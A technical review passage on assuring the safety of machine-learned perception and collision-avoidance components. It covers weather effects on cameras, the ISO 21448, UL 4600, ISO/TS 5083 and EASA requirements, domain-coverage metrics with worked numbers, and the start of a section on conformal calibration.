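In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use a generator that takes an observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, instead of an abstract parameter δ. They widen their safety margins to cover any gap between generated and real data up to a chosen radius. They tested the method on the movements of simulated traffic participants, where a single prediction error summarises each run. Applying it to a camera would require a similarly simple measure of the detector's performance.

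*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) analyses a generator and a classifier as one combined network, which also makes it possible to prove that the classifier handles everything the generator can produce within a range of δ. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that the contest's benchmark for this type of proof was still a classifier of slanted handwritten digits, which is a far smaller problem than a street scene in fog.

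### Where the fog formula fails

Koschmieder's formula with a single β assumes uniform fog, which Sakaridis and colleagues call a strong assumption. Suppose a roadside station measures 1,000 m visibility, but fog with 100 m visibility fills the gap between the car and a pedestrian 50 m away. Only 22% of the pedestrian's light gets through, instead of the 86% implied by the station's reading, so a pixel can differ by 0.64 from its predicted value. The calculation remains valid if the ODD's limit applies to the thickest fog along the line of sight, but the car then has to detect that fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports that its detector missed too many objects in fog when it used one threshold for all weather, and that its camera-only weather estimators could not isolate fog.

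Drops on the lens degrade the image locally, with no fixed relation to distance. If they cover 2% of the image, they change pixel values by at most 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but one drop can hide a distant pedestrian completely. The rain rate doesn't determine where the drops land or how quickly a wiper removes them. Glare also acts locally. Once a pixel reaches its maximum value, the camera records no further detail there. Whether a pixel reaches that value depends on both the illuminance and the angle between the sun and the lens.

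At night, street lamps and headlights illuminate the fog unevenly, so the airlight A is no longer constant. Sakaridis and colleagues note that the assumption of constant airlight is generally valid only by day. The car's own headlights also add a glow that depends on the density of the fog, so A changes along with β. The earlier bound of 0.39 for a pedestrian at 50 m assumed that only β changed.

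Cameras also process the light they receive, typically by raising its intensity to a power of about 1/2.2, which brightens dark areas. When visibility falls from 1,000 m to 200 m, the light from a black object 10 m away in white fog rises from 0.03 to 0.14, but the stored pixel rises from 0.20 to 0.41. That increase of 0.21 is almost twice the 0.11 in the table. *SynFog* (2024) therefore simulates the whole process from the scene to the stored image. It also provides the raw sensor data, which the formula describes more directly than it does the stored image.

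Automatic exposure makes a limit on illuminance even harder to convert. If the light falls from 2,000 to 200 lux at dusk, a camera can keep its images equally bright by exposing each one for ten times as long. But if the exposure lengthens from 2 to 20 milliseconds, a car travelling at 40 km/h moves 22 cm during each image instead of 2 cm, and nearby pedestrians blur. If the camera amplifies its signal instead, its images become noisier. Engineers therefore have to measure L for light on the complete camera, including its exposure software, and repeat the measurement when that software changes.

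## What safety standards ask to be shown

A manufacturer that has measured how weather changes its camera's images still has to persuade an assessor or regulator that the car is safe enough, and safety standards set out what that argument should contain. None of the definitions, objectives and published scopes discussed here mentions an ambiguity set or its radius, but several would allow one as part of a wider argument.

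### Hazards without a fault

An automatic braking system can mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brake hard, even though nothing in the car has broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems.

ISO 21448 calls the weakness behind such an error a *functional insufficiency*. This can be an insufficiency of specification, such as the omission of uncommon road signs, or a performance insufficiency, such as a sensor's limited range. A *triggering condition* is a condition in a scenario that activates the weakness. For the pedestrian detector, heavy rain could trigger a performance insufficiency. High-visibility clothing could trigger an insufficiency of specification if nobody had listed clothing among the things the detector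 must handle.

The standard also sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. If a manufacturer doesn't know that its detector fails to detect pedestrians in high-visibility clothing at night, that scenario is unknown and hazardous. A test like AAA's makes the scenario known, and a successful repair then makes it non-hazardous. The scenario may have been within the car's declared ODD throughout, so the boundary of an ODD doesn't separate known scenarios from unknown ones.

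Clause 10 of ISO 21448 deals with known scenarios. Engineers verify sensing, planning and actuation, then the integrated system, and evaluate the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios. Miss rates for cells such as "rain, night" would belong here. Clause 11 deals with unknown scenarios. Its outputs, as ISO's table of contents shows, are validation results and an evaluation of the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. Clause 13, which ISO added in the 2022 edition, covers the period after customers start using the function. It includes topics to observe in the field and a process for resolving problems.

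The remedies in clause 8 of ISO 21448 include functional restrictions, so a manufacturer could exclude rainy nights from its ODD instead of improving the detector. It would still have some responsibility for rainy nights, because the standard classes switching the system on outside its ODD as misuse, and the manufacturer must consider any misuse it can reasonably foresee.

### From a risk limit to a test target

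Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer chooses an *acceptance criterion*, which can be an accident rate per kilometre derived from traffic statistics. The manufacturer then sets a *validation target*, such as a number of hours without hazardous behaviour, to argue that the system meets the criterion. According to ISO, the target depends on the markets and scenarios in which people will use the system.

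Tests that show a system meets a safety criterion in one market may not show that it does in another. Suppose the criterion is at most one accident per 10 million km. If accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, 30 million km of testing without an accident is enough to show this with 95% confidence. But suppose only 5% of the test distance was in rain, while 25% of driving in the new market is. The tests then included only 1.5 million km in rain, so the accident rate in rain could be as high as 3/1.5 = 2 per million km. If accidents happen only in rain, the overall rate in the new market could be as high as 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 per million km, which is five times the criterion.

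The factor of five is the ratio between the two shares of rain. The manufacturer could compensate by driving either 150 million km with the old mix of weather or 30 million km with a quarter of the distance in rain. A generic total variation radius would not help with a target this strict, because even a radius of 0.001 would allow an accident in one kilometre out of every thousand. For rare failures, engineers instead need a limit on how many times more common each condition can become.

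Annex C of the standard gives guidance on verification and validation. In the 2021 draft that ISO circulated for comment, the annex has sections on an acceptable rate of false braking, on choosing and sampling scenario parameters, and on reducing the amount of validation testing. The sampling method affects what the results mean. If engineers draw rain rates uniformly between 0 and 7.6 mm/h, about two-thirds of their tests will have more than 2.5 mm/h of rain. Uniform sampling is a good way to find failures, but the engineers must reweight the results to estimate a failure rate on real roads.

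A second edition of ISO 21448 will replace the 2022 edition. It was a working draft on 3 July 2026, and ISO's entry for it gives the same scope as the 2022 edition.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) is the third and latest edition of UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. It requires a *safety case*. In slides on the first edition, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) explain that a safety case's claims define what "safe" means, its arguments give reasons to believe the claims, and its evidence supplies the data.

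The earlier four-cell calculation could form part of such a case:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector misses at most 3.85% of pedestrians within its declared domain. |
| Argument | The miss rate in each cell is known, exposure stays within 0.15 of the test shares, and the residual shift is zero. |
| Evidence | Tests in every cell, weather and traffic records, and trials in new places |

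The 0.15 in the argument is a radius, which UL 4600 allows, but the standard has no rule for deciding whether 0.15 is the right number. UL says the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering Technology in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

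The standard lists *prompts*, which are topics that a safety case should address, ranging from mandatory to recommended. Fratrik and Nneji include violations of the ODD among the abnormal conditions that a safety case should cover. UL describes the lists as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add whatever is relevant to their product and its ODD. A developer who forgot about clothing could therefore work through every prompt and still have an incomplete case. UL calls its requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient.

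The independent assessor who reviews the safety case may work for the developer. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, writes in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that this assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team make the detailed technical assessment. The assessor should notice a radius of 0.15 that has no source, but judging whether the weather records support it would be left mostly to the developer's own staff. Outsiders may never see the radius, because the developer doesn't have to publish the safety case.

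UL 4600 also relies on feedback after release. Fratrik and Nneji describe *safety performance indicators*, which developers use to check whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether field data look as expected. In the four-cell example, the exposure shift exceeds 0.15 if rainy nights account for more than 20% of encounters. If 130 of the first 500 encounters (26%) take place on rainy nights, the developer should investigate, although a single wet week could produce the same figure.

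An indicator for the residual shift is harder to build. A detector's output doesn't show which pedestrians it missed, so engineers need a second sensor or human labels on recorded images to measure the miss rate in operation. They can then compare that rate with the test results from the same cell.

### Collision rates and AI elements

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) covers the design, verification, validation and operation of automated driving systems. Its worked examples include a quantitative criterion for acceptable risk and a validation based on computed collision rates. To compute a collision rate, engineers multiply the frequency of each situation by the chance of a collision in it and add up the results, so they need an exposure distribution, which gives those frequencies.

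In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) propose using the two standards together. They describe the safety case in ISO/TS 5083 as proof of acceptable safety for specific features and environments. On that reading, a robotaxi company can't simply reuse one city's safety case in another. ISO/TS 5083 also covers field monitoring and managing changes during operation, which matter because a software update can alter the exposure distribution and the camera images.

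ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, focuses on the AI elements of road vehicles, such as the pedestrian detector. It covers risks from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and it extends the safety argument to the data used for training and testing.

### European aviation objectives

The aviation regulator EASA gives more detail about the evidence for a learned component. Its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates the current version, Issue 02, to 6 March 2024. The paper sets objectives and suggests ways to meet them, called "anticipated means of compliance". EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance.

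Two of the objectives address coverage of the ODD, but only in their suggested means of compliance. Objective DM-08 requires an applicant to confirm that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate, and its suggested means include showing that the test data cover the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Objective LM-16 requires the applicant to confirm that verification of the trained model is complete. Its suggested means include performance results that cover all pairs of ODD parameters, and checks of the model's stability across the whole ODD. An applicant could propose other means, and the paper doesn't specify how finely to divide each parameter.

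A data set is complete if it has enough examples from every part of the domain, and representative if it has them in the right proportions. A data set with 1,000 images from each of the four cells in the earlier example might be complete, but rainy nights would make up 25% of it instead of 5%. EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each. To check representativeness, it suggests standard statistical tests that compare the data with the expected distribution. It also acknowledges that reliable information about the distributions in an ODD is hard to obtain.

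Passing one of these tests doesn't establish a radius. Suppose 10% of operating encounters take place in rain, but only 5 of 100 test images show rain. A Z-test, one of the tests EASA lists, gives

(0.05 − 0.10) / √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = −1.67

This result is within the usual limits of ±1.96, so the data set passes despite an exposure shift of 0.05. If 500 of 10,000 images show rain, the shift is the same but the result is −16.7, so the data set fails even though its larger size gives better evidence about the detector. To support a radius, engineers should instead report the estimated distance between the distributions and its uncertainty.

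Nobody can list every possible background in an image, so EASA suggests a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it belongs to the expected distribution. Such a function could reveal unfamiliar images, but its output is not a distance and doesn't bound the miss rate. The paper also lists errors that arise when developers use different cameras during design and in operation, which is an example of residual shift.

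The suggested means for another objective, LM-02, come closer to deriving a radius from an ODD. Under them, the size of the disturbances in stability tests should be representative of the ODD. But this limits only changes to individual inputs, such as sensor noise, not changes in how often each input occurs. It also wouldn't make pixel certificates practical for fog, which changes pixels far more than such certificates allow. For snow and fog, the paper suggests test cases instead.

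For conditions beyond the training data, the objectives and the suggested ways of meeting them include detecting unusual inputs, testing the model on such inputs and recording data during operation. If an applicant wants to use an approved system at another airport, objectives DM-08 and LM-16 apply again.

### Generalisation bounds

Objective LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A *generalisation bound* limits the gap between the error rate measured during development and the rate expected in operation. In EASA's notation, the gap is less than ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. Here ε is a difference between error rates, not the radius of an ambiguity set, which has the same symbol.

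EASA gives a classic example of such a bound:

gap < √( (d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

N is the number of training examples, and d is the *VC dimension*, which measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit. If d and N are both one million and δ is 5%, the bound is 0.83. A detector that missed 2% of pedestrians in training could then miss 85% in operation. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the training set is unreasonably large.

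Applicants can instead calculate a bound from a separate test set, without considering the model's complexity. With 10,000 independent test encounters, a standard inequality limits the gap to about 0.012 with 95% confidence. This is small enough to be useful, but the bound is valid only if the test encounters come from the operating distribution.

In an application to EASA, a radius fits most naturally here. Suppose the detector misses 2.2% of pedestrians in 10,000 tests, and other evidence supports a radius of 0.02, meaning that the total variation distance between test and operating images is at most 0.02. The miss rate in operation is then at most 2.2% + 1.2% + 2% = 5.4%. The first two terms are the observed miss rate and a margin for sampling error, both of which come from the tests. The third requires the evidence about exposure and residual shift.

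Another objective, LM-14, would complicate such an application, because it requires applicants to verify their bounds using the test data. Ordinary test data can't confirm an allowance for conditions that differ from the tests. An applicant could get some evidence by setting aside all the data from a few airports, developing the model on the rest, and measuring how much its error rate rises at the airports set aside. This would support the allowance for similar airports, though not for every airport the ODD permits.

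EASA's requirements are still developing. In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was moving towards such requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting objectives related to concepts such as a component's ODD.

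### A radius as evidence

The table compares four of these documents.

| Document | Object covered | Measure of coverage | Treatment of unknowns | Are frequencies required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Intended function of a road vehicle | Validation targets that the manufacturer chooses | Separate evaluation of residual risk; field observation | Yes, if the criterion is an accident rate |
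| UL 4600 | Safety case for an autonomous product | No single measure; the developer must argue its case | Non-exhaustive prompts; indicators checked in the field | Only if the developer's claims depend on them |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving system | Validation metrics, with collision rates as an example | Field monitoring; change management | Yes, for computed collision rates |
| EASA's concept paper | Learned component and the software around it | Completeness, representativeness and all pairs of ODD parameters | Detection of unusual inputs; tests outside the domain; recorded data | Yes, to show representativeness |

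A manufacturer could use a radius with any of the four, but would have to justify it with evidence beyond the ODD definition. UL 4600 is the most open to this because it leaves the form of the argument to the developer. EASA's objectives fit the mathematics best, since they already call for numerical bounds. Under ISO 21448, a radius could help set a validation target, provided it limits the kind of change that matters for rare accidents.

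The coverage measures in the table aren't enough to determine the radius. Suppose a test set has 999,997 images from dry days and one from each of the other three cells. It covers every cell, and therefore every pair of weather and light conditions. But if the cells have the same shares in operation as in the earlier four-cell example, the exposure shift is still 0.30, and a single image from a rainy night is almost no evidence about the miss rate on rainy nights.

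## Measuring how much of the domain has been tested

*Domain coverage* is the share of a declared domain that tests have reached. Engineers calculate it in several ways, and the same set of tests can score anywhere from 0% to more than 200% depending on the method. Even a perfect score doesn't put an upper bound on the pedestrian detector's miss rate. To bound it, engineers also need enough tests at each tested condition to estimate the miss rate there, and they need to know how fast that rate can change between tested conditions.

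### Four tests and eight scores

Suppose the detector's domain has three parameters: rain, darkness and speed. Each runs from 0 to 1, so the domain is a cube. Engineers run four tests at corners of the cube: slow on a dry day, fast on a dry night, fast on a rainy day and slow on a rainy night. They also divide each parameter's range into two halves, or *bins*, which gives eight cells.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
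|---|---|---|
| Single parameters | Share of the 6 bins that contain a test | 100% |
| Pairs | Share of the 12 pairs of bins, such as "rain, night", that contain a test | 100% |
| Full bin product | Share of the 8 cells that contain a test | 50% |
| Convex hull | Share of the cube inside the smallest dent-free shape around the tests | 33% |
| Whole spheres, radius 0.5 | Total volume of spheres around the tests, divided by the cube's volume | 209% |
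| Trimmed spheres, radius 0.5 | The same, without the parts outside the cube | 26% |
| Trimmed spheres, radius 0.7 | The same, with larger spheres | 72% |
| Micro-domains | Share of the 4 combinations of weather and light with tests at both speeds | 0% |

The score for pairs is 100% even though nobody has tested a fast drive on a rainy night, which may well be the most dangerous cell. The convex hull leaves out that corner, but its score would stay at 33% if the engineers added a million tests inside the hull. The sphere scores depend mainly on the radius, and counting whole spheres gives an impossible result because seven eighths of each lies outside the cube. Stefani and colleagues report that Hirschle and colleagues found these weaknesses in hulls and spheres and proposed density estimates instead.

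A density estimate places a smooth bump on each test and adds the bumps together. With Gaussian bumps of standard deviation 0.5, the density is 39% of its value at a tested corner when measured at an untested corner, and 85% at the centre of the cube, even though the nearest test is 0.87 away from the centre. The estimate shows where tests are sparse, but engineers must choose both a bump width and a threshold to calculate what share of the domain has been tested.

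Scores based on volume also depend on the scale used for each parameter. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines coverage as the verified share of a scenario space, whose volume is the product of the continuous parameters' ranges and the number of discrete combinations. Suppose a domain permits visibility from 500 m to 10,000 m, and tests cover everything above 1,000 m. The tests cover 95% of the range if visibility is measured in metres, but only 47% if it is measured as reciprocal visibility, which better matches the effect of fog on a camera.

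### Combinations of a few parameters

Counting cells is simple, but their number grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, give an example with 20 conditions, each divided into three classes, which makes 3²⁰, or about 3.49 billion, cells. The conditions form only 190 pairs, each with nine combinations of classes, for a total of 1,710 combinations.

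Their measure, *k-projection coverage*, generalises the count of pairs. Engineers choose k conditions, ignore the others and count which combinations of classes appear in the data. They repeat this for every choice of k conditions and divide the total found by the total possible. With k = 1 this is the single-parameter score, and with k equal to the number of conditions it is the full bin product. For triples, the 20 conditions give 1,140 × 27 = 30,780 combinations. (The paper prints 10,260, apparently because it multiplied by 9 instead of 27.)

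One image can cover many pairs, so far fewer images than pairs may be needed. Cheng and colleagues tested this on six driving conditions, including weather, the curve of the road and oncoming traffic. They started with five images, and their software repeatedly chose the new scene that would cover the most missing pairs. After six synthetic images, the only pair still missing was an impossible one, because a car can't drive in the second lane of a one-lane road. But the conditions form 72 possible cells, so the 11 images covered at most 15% of them.

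Engineers can also give each important class a weight that sets how many images it requires. If rain and night each have a weight of 3, the pair "rain, night" needs nine images. This prevents a single image from completing an important pair, but an expert has to choose the weights.

Tests can score high on pair coverage and still miss a pair. If the tests in the cube example missed only "rain, night", they would cover 11 of 12 pairs, or 92%. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) includes a stricter measure, the share of parameter groups whose combinations reach a required level of coverage. If that level is 100%, only two of the three groups pass, and the score is 67%.

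These measures help most with planning data collection. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* uses combinations of environmental features to find where a dataset lacks images. EASA's suggested check of all pairs of ODD parameters could do the same. Checking pairs would reveal failures that depend on one or two conditions, but could miss one that requires rain, darkness and speed together.

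### Small domains in a railway yard

Another way to limit the number of cells is to start with a small part of the domain. In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) did this for a locomotive that moves wagons in a Munich railway yard. Their *micro-domain* was a single route from one track to another, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They divided the route into four scenarios with increasingly complicated track layouts.

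Every obstacle in the simulated yard was a cube, because the locomotive must stop for anything in its path and doesn't need to identify it. The cubes' edges ranged from 0 m (no obstacle) to 3 m (roughly the size of a freight wagon) in steps of 0.5 m. Combining these seven sizes with eight variations of the scenarios gave 56 tests.

The tests revealed several faults. With its default settings, the software that groups laser readings into objects worked on small cubes but became unreliable on cubes of about 2 m and failed on larger ones. Engineers who tested only the smallest permitted obstacle, assuming it was the hardest to detect, would have missed this. The digital map had only 27 points for a 1.5 km route, so on curves the locomotive stopped for objects beside its path. On an empty track it drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

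Schäfer and Cichon suggest that generic shapes could make a complete list of obstacles unnecessary. This is plausible for a laser system that only checks whether the track is clear, although a cube doesn't represent a thin cable or a surface that reflects little light. Generic shapes would not work for a camera-based pedestrian detector, whose performance depends on what people look like. Completing one micro-domain gives no evidence about the others, so engineers must still count how many remain.

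### Counting cells for collision avoidance

Stefani and colleagues applied a full bin product to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that uses a neural network to tell pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the *intruder*. The system's domain has five parameters.

| Parameter | Declared range | Original bins | Bins in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
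| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 values | 9 | 1 |
| Total cells | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

Their method has five steps. Engineers first group related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, provided this doesn't hide a difference that matters for safety. The study skipped this step because VerticalCAS has so few parameters. Engineers then analyse the dependencies between parameters and turn them into constraints that remove impossible or harmless combinations. Next they divide each parameter into bins, ideally with finer bins where small changes matter more for safety. The study used equal bins, with an altitude bin of 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. Finally, the coverage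 test counts a cell as covered if at least one recorded state falls inside it. Software lists the empty cells so that engineers can simulate them.

The study used two constraints. One removes states in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to come within 100 feet of each other before their closest approach. At a maximum vertical rate of 3,200 ft/min, the largest relevant separation after τ seconds is

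h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 × τ/60)

With 10 seconds left, this is 633 feet, so the study removed states with greater separations. The other constraint removed states in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, such as when the pilot's own aircraft is below the intruder and descending. Together the constraints reduced the 192,000 cells to 76,416.

The data consisted of 1.97 million states recorded in earlier simulations. These states reached 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%). The constraints reduced the domain to 76,416 cells, of which the states had reached 2,001 (2.62%). The constraints therefore removed more than two-thirds of the cells that the states had reached.

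The score is low mostly because of where the simulated flights went. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) shows that if each of N random tests is equally likely to land in any of K cells, the chance of missing at least one cell is at most K(1 − 1/K)^N. For 76,416 cells, about 1.09 million such tests would have a 95% chance of reaching them all. The simulations produced more states than that, but nobody designed them for coverage, and successive moments in a flight are often nearly identical.

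#### The level-flight assumption

Stefani and colleagues' claim that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination depends on the intruder flying level. The declared range lets the intruder climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft/min, but the first step of the reduction, from 55,296,000 cells to 192,000, fixes its vertical rate at zero.

If both aircraft can change altitude, they can approach each other at 6,400 ft/min. The largest relevant separation with 10 seconds left is then 1,167 feet rather than 633 feet, so the altitude constraint removes states that could end in a collision. The paper acknowledges that engineers should add the two maximum rates in this case. The other constraint also fails. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 600 feet below the intruder and descending at 500 ft/min, while the intruder descends at 2,500 ft/min. The study treats the pilot's aircraft as moving away,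 but the intruder closes the gap in 18 seconds.

Even with a level intruder, this second constraint assumes that the pilot's aircraft keeps moving away. An aircraft descending now could level off and climb back with 40 seconds left. The altitude constraint allows for this, but the direction constraint doesn't.

Restoring the 32 bins for the intruder's vertical rate would raise the total from 192,000 to 6,144,000 cells before any constraints, and the 6,455 covered cells would make up only 0.1% of that total. Merging the nine values of the previous advice has a similar drawback, because a test with one value gives no direct evidence about how the network responds to the other eight.

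#### Full ranges and empty combinations

The same kind of data can appear to cover more of the domain when each parameter is measured separately. The companion study *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) did this with slightly different ranges and bins. The data reached 90% of the bins for relative altitude, 64% for the aircraft's own vertical rate and 100% for time to closest approach.

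The companion study also compared the observed frequency of each value with an expected distribution. For relative altitude, most states lay within 500 feet of the intruder, while the expected distribution was much wider. The Kullback-Leibler divergence was 1.04, which the study classed as a failure. The same match was rated good on Cramér's V, which adjusts the chi-squared statistic for sample size. The researchers had assumed the expected distribution, and they acknowledge that its width partly explains the poor divergence result.

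The divergence also depends on the minimum probability, or floor, assigned to empty bins, which was set at one in a million to keep the divergence finite. If the expected probability of an empty bin is 1%, that bin adds about 0.09 to the divergence. With a floor of one in a billion, it would add about 0.16. Engineers can use the result to flag a poor match, but they can't use it as a radius without justifying the floor.

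### From tested points to a limit on risk

Coverage can support a limit on risk if the miss rate changes gradually between tests. Suppose every permitted condition z lies within a distance δ of some tested condition zᵢ, and the conditional risk r changes by at most M per unit of distance. Let Uᵢ be an upper confidence bound on the miss rate at zᵢ. Then

r(z) ≤ r(zᵢ) + Mδ ≤ Uᵢ + Mδ

The miss rate anywhere in the domain is therefore at most the highest Uᵢ plus Mδ. For example, if the highest bound at any tested point is 12%, M is 0.3 and δ is 0.05, the limit is 13.5%. Like the earlier limit from the worst cell, this limit applies however often each condition occurs, provided the residual shift is zero. All the bounds Uᵢ must also hold simultaneously.

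*A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) defines a set of points that covers a domain in this way. Engineers can place the points on a grid or take them from recorded runs, and can choose a different spacing for each parameter.

The number of test points needed depends heavily on the number of parameters, d. Suppose each parameter runs from 0 to 1, and the distance between two conditions is the largest difference in any one parameter. If changing one parameter raises the miss rate by at most 10 percentage points per unit, then M is 0.1d. Each grid point covers the conditions within δ of it, which form a cube with sides of 2δ, so covering the domain takes (1/(2δ))^d points.

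| Parameters | M | Points with δ = 0.05 | Resulting Mδ | Points needed for Mδ = 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1.5 points | 3,375 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 million | 3 points | 729 million |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10 billion | 5 points | 98 quadrillion |

A grid is therefore practical for three parameters but not for ten. The calculation also assumes that each test lies at the centre of its cube. If a test can lie anywhere in its cube, the farthest condition may be a whole bin width away, which doubles δ.

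If the risk jumps, there is no finite M, so no number of points is enough. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* derives a related bound on the error of a model of an environment, and its counterexample is a wall, where the environment's behaviour changes abruptly. Tests on either side of an unknown jump can look consistent with a small M.

#### Getting more from each test

Engineers need fewer tests if each one returns a continuous margin instead of success or failure. Suppose a simulated car stops 3 m from a pedestrian, and this gap shrinks by at most 10 m per unit of distance in the domain. If the simulation has no randomness, a single run proves that the car avoids a collision under all conditions less than 0.3 units from the one tested. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) uses the same reasoning to prove that a system's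 state moves towards a stable point. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (2021) uses it to calculate upper and lower bounds on a failure probability from a limited number of runs.

Dividing the domain only where the result is unclear also reduces the work. In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) run simulations in a large region, fit a simpler model to the results, and classify the region as safe, unsafe or unknown. If it is unknown, they split it. Splitting along every parameter would soon produce too many regions, so they use the model's uncertainty to choose the splits. Their guarantee is a probability under a user-supplied distribution of parameters, so it doesn't cover every condition in a region, whereas the limit with Mδ does.

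### One test per cell or a claim about each cell

A cell counts as covered after a single test, but a detector that misses 12% of pedestrians in that cell still has an 88% chance of passing that test. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety. They point to a software-testing model in which running faulty code reveals the fault only if it corrupts the program's state and the corruption reaches the output.

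Engineers need 299 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one cell is below 1%, according to the zero-failure formula given earlier. Testing all 76,416 cells this way would take about 22.8 million tests. Each cell's result would be a separate claim with up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If the true failure rate were exactly 1% in every cell, about 3,800 cells would still pass by chance.

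A simple correction divides the permitted 5% among all the cells. Each cell then needs 1,417 tests without a failure, for a total of about 108 million tests. At ten simulated encounters per second, these would take about 125 days, which is feasible in a simulator but not on real flights. The tests in each cell must also match the mix of conditions inside it, or engineers need a value of M to allow for the difference.

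Weng and colleagues need far fewer runs because they make a weaker claim. They call a system "almost safe" if, when started from any but a small share ε of the covering points, it stays within the covered set of states. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, 299 independent runs without a failure are enough, whatever the number of parameters. But if the 76,416 cells were equally likely covering points, up to 764 could still be unsafe.

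### Testing every cell or sampling by frequency

Sampling by frequency takes 299 tests in total, but it bounds only the average failure rate under one exposure distribution. The 108 million tests give a bound that holds for any mix of the 76,416 cells. The extra tests are worthwhile only if the mix may change a great deal or if the failure rate has to be low in every cell.

Wiesbrock argues that combinatorial test results are not valid without statistical information about where the system will operate. This is right for an average failure rate. For example, one of the measures in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* treats equal numbers of tests for each value as ideal, so half the tests would be in rain even for a town where it rains 7.7% of the time. But the argument doesn't apply to a limit on the failure rate in each cell, because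 that limit doesn't depend on how often the cell's conditions occur.

Frequency sampling can easily miss a rare but dangerous cell. Suppose a cell accounts for one in 10,000 encounters and the detector fails in all of them. 3,000 tests sampled by frequency would have only a 26% chance of reaching that cell, while testing every cell once would reveal the problem. The cell adds only 0.01 percentage points to the current miss rate, but it would add 5 points in a new city where it accounts for 5% of encounters.

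However, testing every cell equally can waste effort on conditions that rarely occur, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge. Most engineers will need to combine the two approaches by running some tests in every important cell and using exposure data to weight the results. Rabe likewise proposes checking both the number of data points for each scenario and whether their distribution is unbiased.

Stefani and colleagues would also let engineers leave out improbable cells if the certification authority agrees. The omitted cells can raise the overall failure rate by as much as their total probability, so engineers should limit that total rather than the probability of each cell. For example, leaving out 70,000 cells with a probability of one in 10 million each could raise the failure rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points, which is most of a 1% target.

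## Calibrating a guarantee for each condition

Engineers can use test results to adjust a detector. If it misses too many pedestrians in fog, they can lower the confidence it needs to report one there, though this also causes more false alarms. With *conformal* methods, they can set the size of the adjustment so that the average error rate stays within a chosen limit. The limit holds only if new data come from the same distribution as the test data. To allow for a shift, engineers can either calibrate for every distribution within a large radius of the test distribution or calibrate separately for each condition.

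### A margin from past errors

Suppose a car estimates the distance to each pedestrian, and its braking software needs an interval that contains the true distance 90% of the time. *Conformal prediction* builds one from past errors. The engineers collect n calibration encounters that they didn't use for training, measure the error in each and sort the errors by size. The margin is the k-th smallest error, where

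k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

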